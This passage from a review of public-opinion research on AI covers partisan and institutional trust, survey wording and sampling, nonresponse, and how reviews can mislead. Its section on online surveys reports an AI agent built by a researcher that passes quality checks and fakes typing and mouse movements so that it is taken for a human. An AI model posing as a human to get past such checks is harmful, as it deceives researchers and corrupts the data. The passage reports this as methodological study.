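In the older American research, liberals viewed self-driving cars more favourably than conservatives did. Peng's 2020 study, which Biały and colleagues review, also found that people who were familiar with the cars or knew more about science were less concerned about them and less supportive of restrictive rules. These links were weaker among conservatives. One explanation is that people accept new information more readily when it suits their political outlook, so the same safety facts could reassure some people but not others.

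In the 2024 British survey, by contrast, people on the right were more favourable than those on the left to every use of AI except driverless cars. Sippy and colleagues still found these differences after adjusting for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, but the links between political views and attitudes to AI were fairly weak.

Left-wing and right-wing people differed more in their concerns than in the benefits they saw. For example, 36% of the left-wing group and 35% of the right-wing group thought mental health chatbots were beneficial, but 68% of the left-wing group were concerned about them, compared with 59% of the right-wing group. Showing left-wing voters more benefits might therefore do little to close the gap.

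The survey also compared libertarians, who put more weight on personal freedom, with authoritarians, who put more weight on social order:

| Use of AI | Libertarian net score | Authoritarian net score |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Robotic care assistants | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Driverless cars | −0.4 | −0.9 |

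Authoritarians were more favourable to the two uses that give officials more power, while libertarians were more favourable to the two that could give people more choice in how they travel or receive care. A survey only about AI in general could miss these differences because they would partly cancel out.

In the United States, Democrats are now more concerned about AI than Republicans, contrary to what one would expect from Peng's study. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that in early October, Republicans and older men were both more favourable to AI than Americans overall.

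These party positions are recent. Gottfried and colleagues found that in February 2026, 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up 20 points from 2024. Among Republicans, the figure fell from 70% to 61%. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to lack confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly (65% against 53%), although there had been no meaningful difference between the parties two years earlier.

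The most likely reason views of government changed is that Donald Trump, a Republican, replaced Joe Biden, a Democrat, as president in January 2025. People tend to have more confidence in a government run by their own party, on any subject. Views of companies may have changed for a similar reason if voters associate the AI industry with the president. If so, another change of government could reverse the parties' positions again.

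Overall opinion of AI can also change quickly. Navigator Research found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in October 2026, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Some of that change could be chance, but it is another reason not to assume that a party gap found in one poll will last.

The British differences may be more durable because Sippy and colleagues measured general political values rather than support for a party. The Labour Party was in government during the survey, yet the left was less favourable than the right to most uses. But there is only one such British survey, so nobody can yet say whether the pattern has lasted. Support for regulation was equally high among left-wing and right-wing respondents.

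### Trust in institutions

Most people can't inspect a government's software, so they may judge it by what they think of the government. Researchers call this trust transfer, meaning that trust in an institution extends to the technology it uses. It would explain why people could accept a program in one agency but reject the same program in another.

The clearest evidence on trust that Biały and colleagues review is from Asia. In a 2021 Taiwanese study, people with more confidence in government and companies were more accepting of AI. A 2024 study there found that trust carried over between administrative processes, local government, political leaders and the government's AI systems. In Thailand, also in 2024, trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government as a whole, and also on whether people thought the system was transparent, accurate and reliable.

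These results may also arise because some people are more trusting in general, whether of politicians, strangers or software. American studies support this explanation to some extent, since people who trust others more, or who feel secure in close relationships, also tend to trust AI more. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could describe an identical system to everyone and vary at random which organisation runs it. If trust transfers from the operator to the system, respondents should trust the system more when told that a more trusted organisation runs it, even though the groups are equally trusting on average.

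When people compare organisations, they often prefer universities and public bodies to companies. In German surveys from 2022, most people were more willing to give their health data to public institutions than to private companies. In British interviews from 2023 about AI in maternity care, participants trusted universities and the National Health Service more than companies to develop the AI, because they expected these institutions to put the public good before profit. Personality alone can't explain this preference, because a generally trusting person would trust both.

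People don't trust an institution to develop AI just because it is public. In a 2020 American survey, respondents trusted the military and university researchers most, and trusted other US government institutions less than technology companies. People seem to judge each institution by its reputation, so a ministry with a poor record may gain little trust by stressing that it built a system itself instead of buying it from a company.

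Trust was also the strongest predictor of opinions about AI in *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”*, ahead of ways of coping with a perceived threat, media use and knowledge. People who trusted AI companies and science had more positive opinions. The link with trust in companies is unsurprising, because someone who thinks AI is harmful is unlikely to trust the companies that make it. The link with trust in science is more informative, since people can form a view of science without thinking about AI.

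Trust may also partly explain why people who find AI useful are more likely to accept it. In *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) combined 40 studies in a statistical model that tests whether one factor works through another. People who considered AI useful trusted it more and had better attitudes to it, and trust and attitudes in turn predicted the intention to use it.

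An indirect effect like this is the product of the effects at each step. Suppose each extra point of perceived usefulness goes with 0.5 points more trust, and each extra point of trust goes with 0.4 points more intention to use AI. One extra point of perceived usefulness would then raise intention by 0.2 points through trust (0.5 × 0.4). This calculation assumes that perceived usefulness comes first, which correlations alone can't show.

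In the Belgian experiment on government AI projects, giving people general information about how ethical the AI was barely changed their trust or support.

Trust transfer may explain the weak effect. People who distrust a government have little reason to believe its stated good intentions, and those who already trust it don't need persuading. People also can't learn much from general principles about whether a particular system works. By contrast, a 2023 Swiss study found that certification labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. A label suggests that someone has checked the system, so people may accept it without relying on the operator's word.

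## How far the surveys and the reviews can be relied on

The margin of error that pollsters publish covers only sampling error, the chance difference between a random sample and the population. In most large surveys about AI, this error is small compared with the effect of question wording. Reviews carry over the faults of the surveys they combine and can add others.

### Sampling error and wording

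Suppose half of a population favours some use of AI, and a pollster asks 1,000 people picked at random. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the sample's figure and the true one, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. About 95% of such samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so the margin of error is 1.96 × 1.6 ≈ 3.1 points. A sample four times as large would halve it.

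Wording can change a result by 20 points or more. In 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm them personally was 22 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll than in Pew's. The two questions differed in several ways, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But in Horowitz's experiment on autonomous weapons, where he controlled the descriptions, support also varied by 20 points depending on the description. Sampling error is unlikely to explain differences this large, because a poll would need to have as few as 24 respondents for its margin of error to reach 20 points.

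This is mainly a problem for claims about levels, such as "most people expect AI to harm them". Trends are more reliable if the question stays the same. The 14-point rise in American concern between 2022 and 2023 is far too large to be sampling error, and Pew asked the same question in both rounds. Comparisons between uses of AI are also more reliable when the same people answer the same question about each use. Researchers can measure the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) asked one group whether "AI" needed careful management, another about "robots", and a third about "AI and robots".

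### What people take "AI" to mean

Surveys define AI in very different ways, if they define it at all. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 and told them that AI was the ability of computers to "learn and act like humans". The 2019 survey described AI as computer systems that do tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence, and added randomly chosen examples such as translation. A German questionnaire, IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends Wave3 Survey*, limits AI to generative systems such as ChatGPT and voice assistants such as Siri. People who have just read the German definition are probably not thinking about weapons or welfare decisions when they answer.

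Describing computers as acting like humans may itself affect survey answers. *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that critics say such language sets misleading expectations.

The name given to a system can affect how people judge it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two experiments. In the first, 397 people each rated one of ten terms. They rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than a "computer" or an "automated system", and more human-like than most of the other terms. In the second, 622 people read scenarios from Min Kyung Lee's study of decisions at work, with only the name of the decision-maker changed. They trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence" and considered it fairer. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in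 *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, found in two studies that people preferred "algorithm" to "chatbot".

But the label made no significant difference when people judged whether a system or a human would be better at each of 13 tasks. They rated systems highest at predicting the weather and identifying faces, and lowest at diagnosing mental illness. The label also didn't affect people's ratings on a seven-question scale of how just the procedure was. Langer and colleagues suggest that label effects may cancel out over several questions. Overall, people were also more favourable to software that assigns work than to software that evaluates it, as in Lee's original study.

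Differences in labels make it hard to compare the level of trust in a study of "algorithms" with the level in a study of "AI". They matter less for the finding that people prefer automation for some tasks over others. Researchers can reduce the problem by using one label throughout and asking several questions about each attitude.

### Opinions on unfamiliar systems

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey from late 2024, only 18% of Britons had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, but 59% were concerned about it. At least 41% were therefore concerned about a use they hadn't heard of. Their answers still have some value, because a person can object to software deciding who gets benefits without knowing that such software exists. But they may change their minds when they learn what the software does and who checks it.

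Giving participants background information doesn't fully make up for their lack of knowledge about AI. *Facilitating public involvement in research about healthcare AI* (Frost, Bosward and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies of public views on medical AI. Participants received background information in 47 of them, yet studies still often listed participants' lack of knowledge as a limitation. The information can also steer people's views, especially if it comes from someone who wants them to accept the technology.

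Results about uses of AI that few people have heard of therefore do not predict well how people will react to a real system. This is less of a problem for driverless cars, which nearly everyone in Britain had heard of, though few people have ridden in one.

One remedy is to test what respondents know and report the informed respondents' answers separately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used three factual questions, whose correct answers were face recognition, the company Anthropic and deepfakes. The questions came after the main experiment, so they couldn't influence it. Respondents counted as knowledgeable only if they got all three right. A finer scale would lose less information, because this one puts people with two correct answers in the same group as people with none.

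### People who give no opinion

Researchers often drop "don't know" answers before they analyse a survey. This can distort the results because such answers are not spread evenly across the population. Binst, Bircan and Smets (2025) analysed a 2019 survey of 27,382 people in the European Union in *A Bourdieusian theory on communicating an opinion about AI governance*. In the survey, 7.0% answered "don't know" when asked whether apps should inform people that they use AI, and 11.9% did so on the more abstract question of how to ensure that developers build AI ethically.

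On the ethics question, the researchers estimated a 1.6% chance that a male professional aged 25 to 34 with a long education and no trouble paying bills would answer "don't know". For a farmer or fisherman who was otherwise the same, the chance was 6.9%. Women, older people and people who struggled to pay their bills most of the time were also less likely to give an opinion. So were people who felt that their voice didn't count in their own country or in the EU, and this feeling partly explained the differences between social groups. Binst and colleagues argue that abstract questions written in the language of experts put off people who don't feel entitled to an opinion on such things.

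Suppose 12% of a sample answer "don't know" and are left out, and half of the rest favour AI. Then 44% of the whole sample are known to favour it, but the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 56%, depending on which way the others lean. Some studies drop far more respondents. One by Vu and Lim, cited by Binst and colleagues, kept 16,672 of 27,901 after removing missing answers. If half of those favoured AI, they would make up about 30% of the original sample, and the true share could be as high as 70%. These are extreme cases, but they show why surveys should report the number of dropped respondents beside the result.

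Large majorities are still majorities when people who gave no opinion are counted. If 88% of people answer and four in five of them want regulation, at least 70% of the whole sample want it. Narrow majorities can't be relied on in the same way, and neither can precise comparisons between rich and poor, or between countries where very different shares of people give an opinion.

It is better for surveys to ask concrete questions and report "don't know" separately from neutral answers than to force everyone to choose, because "I don't know" may be the most accurate answer a person can give. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or didn't know whether AI was a good thing. The combined figure doesn't show how many had no opinion.

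### Who takes part, and how well researchers report it

In *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed 44 academic papers with public surveys about AI, mostly from 2022 and 2023. The median sample of the quantitative studies was 607 people, enough for a margin of error of about four points if the sample were random. Often the sample wasn't random, or the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. Fourteen papers described their samples as representative, and ten didn't report where they had found their participants. Most recruited participants online, which leaves out people without good internet access.

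In 38 of the papers, the researchers didn't report testing their materials before the survey began. Eleven papers had no authors based in the countries they studied, although some authors may have come from those countries. Fifteen didn't disclose their funding, and only one reported several rounds of the same survey. The researchers may have taken steps they didn't report, but readers can't check. The review covered two journals and one publisher's conference papers, so its figures don't apply to polling organisations such as Pew or Gallup.

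In July and August 2023, the same team tried out its own survey, which asked 50 people in each of six countries on six continents open-ended questions about the benefits and risks of AI. All of them spoke fluent English and belonged to Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Tahaei and colleagues point out that they could have advertised the results as coming from "six continents", although the results wouldn't have represented any of those continents. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points.

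Representative surveys can also be unreliable for small groups. Tahaei and colleagues cite one British health survey that found a smoking rate of 1% among Bangladeshi women and another that found 6%, a gap that didn't appear in the white European majority. Weighting can't show how people who never took part would have answered. This usually doesn't distort national totals much, because small groups have little effect on them. Claims about ethnic minorities, disabled people or the very poor need surveys that are designed to reach those groups and use questions already tested with them.

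### Chatbots and careless respondents

Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether AI is filling in online surveys. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that answered survey questions coherently and passed nearly all the usual quality checks. It could also imitate mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors. According to the abstract in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

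Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood had shown only that an agent can complete a survey when given the link. It is much harder for agents to join a commercial panel, build up a believable history and answer many surveys without anyone noticing. They distinguish both cases from that of a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer. The journal that had published Westwood's article rejected their reply. One of its authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the matter, but the distinction is useful.

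Estimates of how many AI agents answer online surveys differ. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of the responses in 12 of the samples, and about 16% in the sample from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older platform, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggests they came from simple scripted bots rather than modern chatbots.

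Prolific paid for this study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test Prolific's tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 questionnaires completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. That is a good result, but the trial covered only five AI systems, and someone trying to cheat would look for one the tool misses.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, which tested seven platforms, points to a bigger problem. Verified humans failed its detection tests about 2% of the time, but the failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. These rates include some false alarms. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2% of people, the share of agents on Prolific would be

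(6 − 2) / (100 − 2) ≈ 4%

and the same sum gives about 8% for CloudResearch and 39% for MTurk. The real shares would be higher if the tests miss some agents, and lower if ordinary participants fail more often than verified ones, for instance because they hurry.

Respondents who use chatbots to help them answer are probably more common than fully automatic ones, at least where the survey asks for written answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory repeatedly saw signs of chatbot use, in up to 45% of submissions. One participant wrote, "I don’t experience confusion in the same way humans do". The paper also cites a study in which up to 24% of online workers used a chatbot after the researchers asked them not to. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly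 a third for text-heavy online tasks. Tahaei and colleagues had already discarded 12 of their 300 responses in 2023 because they seemed to come from AI or a website.

Most survey questions about AI only require a click, so respondents would save little effort by using a chatbot. The risk is greater for research that asks people to answer in their own words, for example by listing the harms they fear. Chatbot answers could also bias the results in favour of AI, since Tao and colleagues found that AI models asked to respond as teachers overstated the benefits of AI.

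For now, dishonest or careless people may do more damage to surveys than machines do. Leib Litman, who co-founded CloudResearch, and colleagues studied suspicious MTurk respondents between 2018 and 2023. When shown pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, 96% of these respondents used the Indian names, such as "brinjal" for an aubergine. They were people in India trying to earn money from surveys, and they tended to answer "yes", which can help someone qualify for more surveys.

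False "yes" answers matter most when the true figure is low. If 5% of a sample say yes to everything, a true figure of 50% becomes 52.5% (0.95 × 50 + 5), but a true figure of 2% becomes 6.9%, more than three times as high. A striking result about a rare behaviour in an online poll therefore needs particular caution.

Surveys that choose people at random and verify who they are remain much safer. Pew's in-person interviews in India and Nigeria can't contain AI agents, and the German hospital experiment drew its panel at random from the population. The studies that Qin and colleagues pooled predate modern agents, but they may still include careless respondents. Newer experiments with paid online volunteers are the most exposed. Researchers can monitor how people type, as *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* did in three studies on Prolific in 2025, but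 Westwood's agent can fake typing. Recruiting people by post or interviewing them in person costs more but is harder to cheat.

### Trust, intentions and behaviour

Trust is one of the most common subjects in research on attitudes to AI, but researchers often leave it undefined. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak et al., 2021) reviewed 83 papers with experiments in which people made decisions with help from AI. Only 22 of the papers defined trust, and they used 11 different definitions. All 11 treated trust as an attitude, but only three mentioned vulnerability, which means the person has something to lose.

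Vereschak and colleagues argue that without vulnerability, an experiment measures confidence instead of trust. A participant who accepts an AI's advice in a made-up medical case won't be harmed if the advice is wrong. Most opinion polls have the same weakness. Answers to a question about willingness to trust AI may show how people expect to act, but they can't show how people would act with their health or money at stake.

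Trust also doesn't always determine what people do. In an example from Vereschak and colleagues, a patient may trust a doctor's advice but be unable to afford the treatment, or may follow the advice without trusting it because there is no other option. Similarly, many people who say they would try a driverless taxi may never do so.

Findings about intentions are weak evidence of how many people will use a system. They are better evidence of which people are more likely to use it, provided that intentions and behaviour are at least somewhat related. This limitation particularly weakens the research on self-driving cars, much of which measures intentions. The experiments pooled by Zehnle and colleagues give little sign that the preference for humans disappears when researchers measure behaviour. A stronger design would offer people a real choice, such as an appointment with either a doctor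 or an AI system, and record what they do.

### How reviews can mislead

Combining many surveys reduces the influence of any one bad question, but if the surveys share the same fault, averaging them gives a more precise figure that is still wrong. The review of 91 surveys on self-driving vehicles, for example, found bias in most of the questionnaires it could check.

Reviewers often count how many studies report a finding, which can hide real effects. Suppose women are slightly more worried about AI than men, but each of ten small surveys has only a 30% chance of detecting the difference. On average, three surveys will report a gender gap and seven won't, so a reviewer who counts them may conclude that there isn't one. A reviewer who pooled the data would be more likely to find it. Counts also depend on what researchers ask about, which makes rankings such as Kuppanda's less reliable. The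 conclusion that patients want human involvement is more secure because experiments also support it.

Counting studies also gives a survey of 264 visitors to a state fair the same weight as a national survey. Weighting by sample size doesn't solve this, since the 13,806 hospital patients surveyed by Busch and colleagues would then outweigh a random sample of 1,000 people. A larger sample reduces chance error but not the bias from surveying people who don't represent the public. Beets and colleagues avoided the problem by including only nationally representative surveys, which left them with 11 studies. Reviewers who want to include other surveys could report the two kinds separately and compare the results.

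When reviews include the same studies, as the health care reviews do, the fact that several of them support a result is weaker evidence that it is well established. The overlap does not weaken the result itself. Reviewers could publish a table showing which studies appear in which reviews, or check for duplicate respondents.

Survey data can also be years old by the time they are published. Binst and colleagues published in 2025, but their data came from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The delay probably matters little for their main finding, since there is no obvious reason why ChatGPT would have made poorer people more confident than richer ones. It matters much more for levels of concern. Frequent surveys of the same people would help. The IWM Tübingen series invites its participants to six rounds, two months apart, and pays them more each time to discourage them from dropping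 out. But people who repeatedly answer questions about AI may start following it more closely than other people do.

### The broadest review by these standards

Biały and colleagues describe their search in enough detail for others to repeat most of it, and they are open about its limits. They included only work in English and found very little from Africa and South America. They also warn that the studies are difficult to compare directly because they asked different questions in different places and years. They therefore looked for consistent patterns and illustrated them with particular studies instead of calculating averages. This is reasonable for such mixed material, but the choice of illustrations depends on the reviewers' judgement.

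The relevance score favoured papers with phrases such as "public attitudes" in the title. A paper called "Would patients accept machine learning?" would get no points for its title, however relevant it was. Following up references helps, but it tends to find older and frequently cited work. Of the 251 items, 18 (about 7%) were literature reviews, so some studies may have influenced the conclusions twice.

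The score from 1 to 5 is a limited guide to a study's quality. It combines the standing of the journal or publisher, the soundness of the method, the sample size and the study's scope, so a huge convenience sample in a famous journal could score higher than a careful small survey. Because the review doesn't pool results, the scores don't give better studies more weight in any calculation. Biały and colleagues also don't describe a second person scoring the papers independently, which is a common way to catch errors and personal bias.

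GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, funded the review through a body called the North West Partnership for Security and Trust. The funding terms required a check before publication, but only for official secrets and for sensitive, classified or personal information. An intelligence agency has an interest in whether the public accepts surveillance, and the funding may help explain why security is the largest single area of use in the review. But there is no sign that the funding changed the findings. The review reports plenty of opposition to surveillance, including low support for tracking people at protests, and the studies it cites are public, so readers can check how it describes them.

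The most dependable conclusions rest on comparisons within one study, such as how support for the same surveillance technology varies with its use. General statements about groups of people are less dependable. For instance, the claim that younger people are more favourable to AI no longer fits American surveys. Conclusions about Western and Asian countries are also less dependable, because they depend heavily on who took part and how many people gave no opinion.

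### Prediction intervals and certainty ratings

*Medical Students’ Attitudes, Perceptions, and Self-Reported Familiarity With AI in Health Care*, a meta-analysis by Zhang, Han and colleagues, shows how a review can be more open about uncertainty. It searched six databases up to April 2026 and combined 96 studies with more than 45,000 students in 37 countries. Medical students aren't typical of the public, but the method would work equally well for public surveys.

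The researchers report two ranges for each result. The confidence interval shows how precisely they know the average across studies. The prediction interval shows where the true figure would probably fall in a new, similar setting, such as a medical school that nobody has surveyed yet. These are some of their results, in percentages of students:

| Outcome | Studies | Average | 95% confidence interval | Prediction interval |
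|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attitude to AI | 44 | 76.9 | 72.2–81.4 | 42.2–98.3 |
| Support for teaching about AI | 38 | 76.6 | 71.8–81.1 | 47.8–96.1 |
| Ethical concerns | 28 | 62.8 | 53.9–71.3 | 21.9–95.0 |
| Trust in decisions made with AI | 8 | 50.6 | 28.5–72.6 | 7.3–93.3 |
| Concern about AI replacing doctors | 32 | 39.9 | 33.6–46.5 | 6.6–80.1 |

The share of students with a positive attitude could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 98% at a particular medical school, even though the average looks precise. The share concerned about AI replacing doctors could range from very few students at one school to four in five at another.

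The second range is wider because it includes real differences between places, and also differences in how the studies asked their questions. In a simplified version, it is the average plus or minus

2 × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the average and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true figures across studies. Suppose the average is 70%, SE is 2 points and τ is 12 points. The confidence interval is about 66% to 74% (70 ± 2 × 2), while the prediction interval is about 46% to 94% (70 ± 24). Four times as many similar studies would cut SE to 1 point and halve the width of the confidence interval, but the prediction interval would still be about 24 points either way. More surveys of the same kind can't make attitudes more alike.

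Few of the other reviews give prediction intervals. Zehnle and colleagues give one for a new comparison between AI and a human, and it is also very wide. When a review gives an average without a prediction interval, readers can easily assume that the result holds everywhere.

Zhang and colleagues also rated their certainty using GRADE, which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. GRADE considers the risk of bias, how much results vary, how precise they are, whether the studies measured the right thing and whether unremarkable results may have gone unpublished. Certainty was very low for every outcome. The studies questioned students only once, many used untested questionnaires, and the prediction intervals were wide. In several cases small studies also gave different results from large ones, which can happen when researchers publish only their more striking findings.

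A "very low" rating means that the true figures could easily be quite different from the averages, not that the averages are wrong. It still seems likely that students at most medical schools view AI favourably, since even the lower end of that prediction interval is not far below half. The evidence on trust doesn't support a similar conclusion, because the average itself is uncertain. Reviews of public attitudes would probably receive similar ratings, because they rely on the same kinds of survey.

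Two reviewers independently selected the studies and extracted their data. The team also recorded how it categorized each question. It compared authors, institutions, dates and survey platforms to find students who might appear in more than one study. Where it couldn't rule out an overlap, it planned to test whether leaving out the study changed the result.

If reviewers had each person's answers instead of only published percentages, they could apply the same cut-off to every survey, weight each sample to match its population and remove duplicate respondents. The database that Dreksler and colleagues describe contains survey questions, and its creators may add the raw data later.
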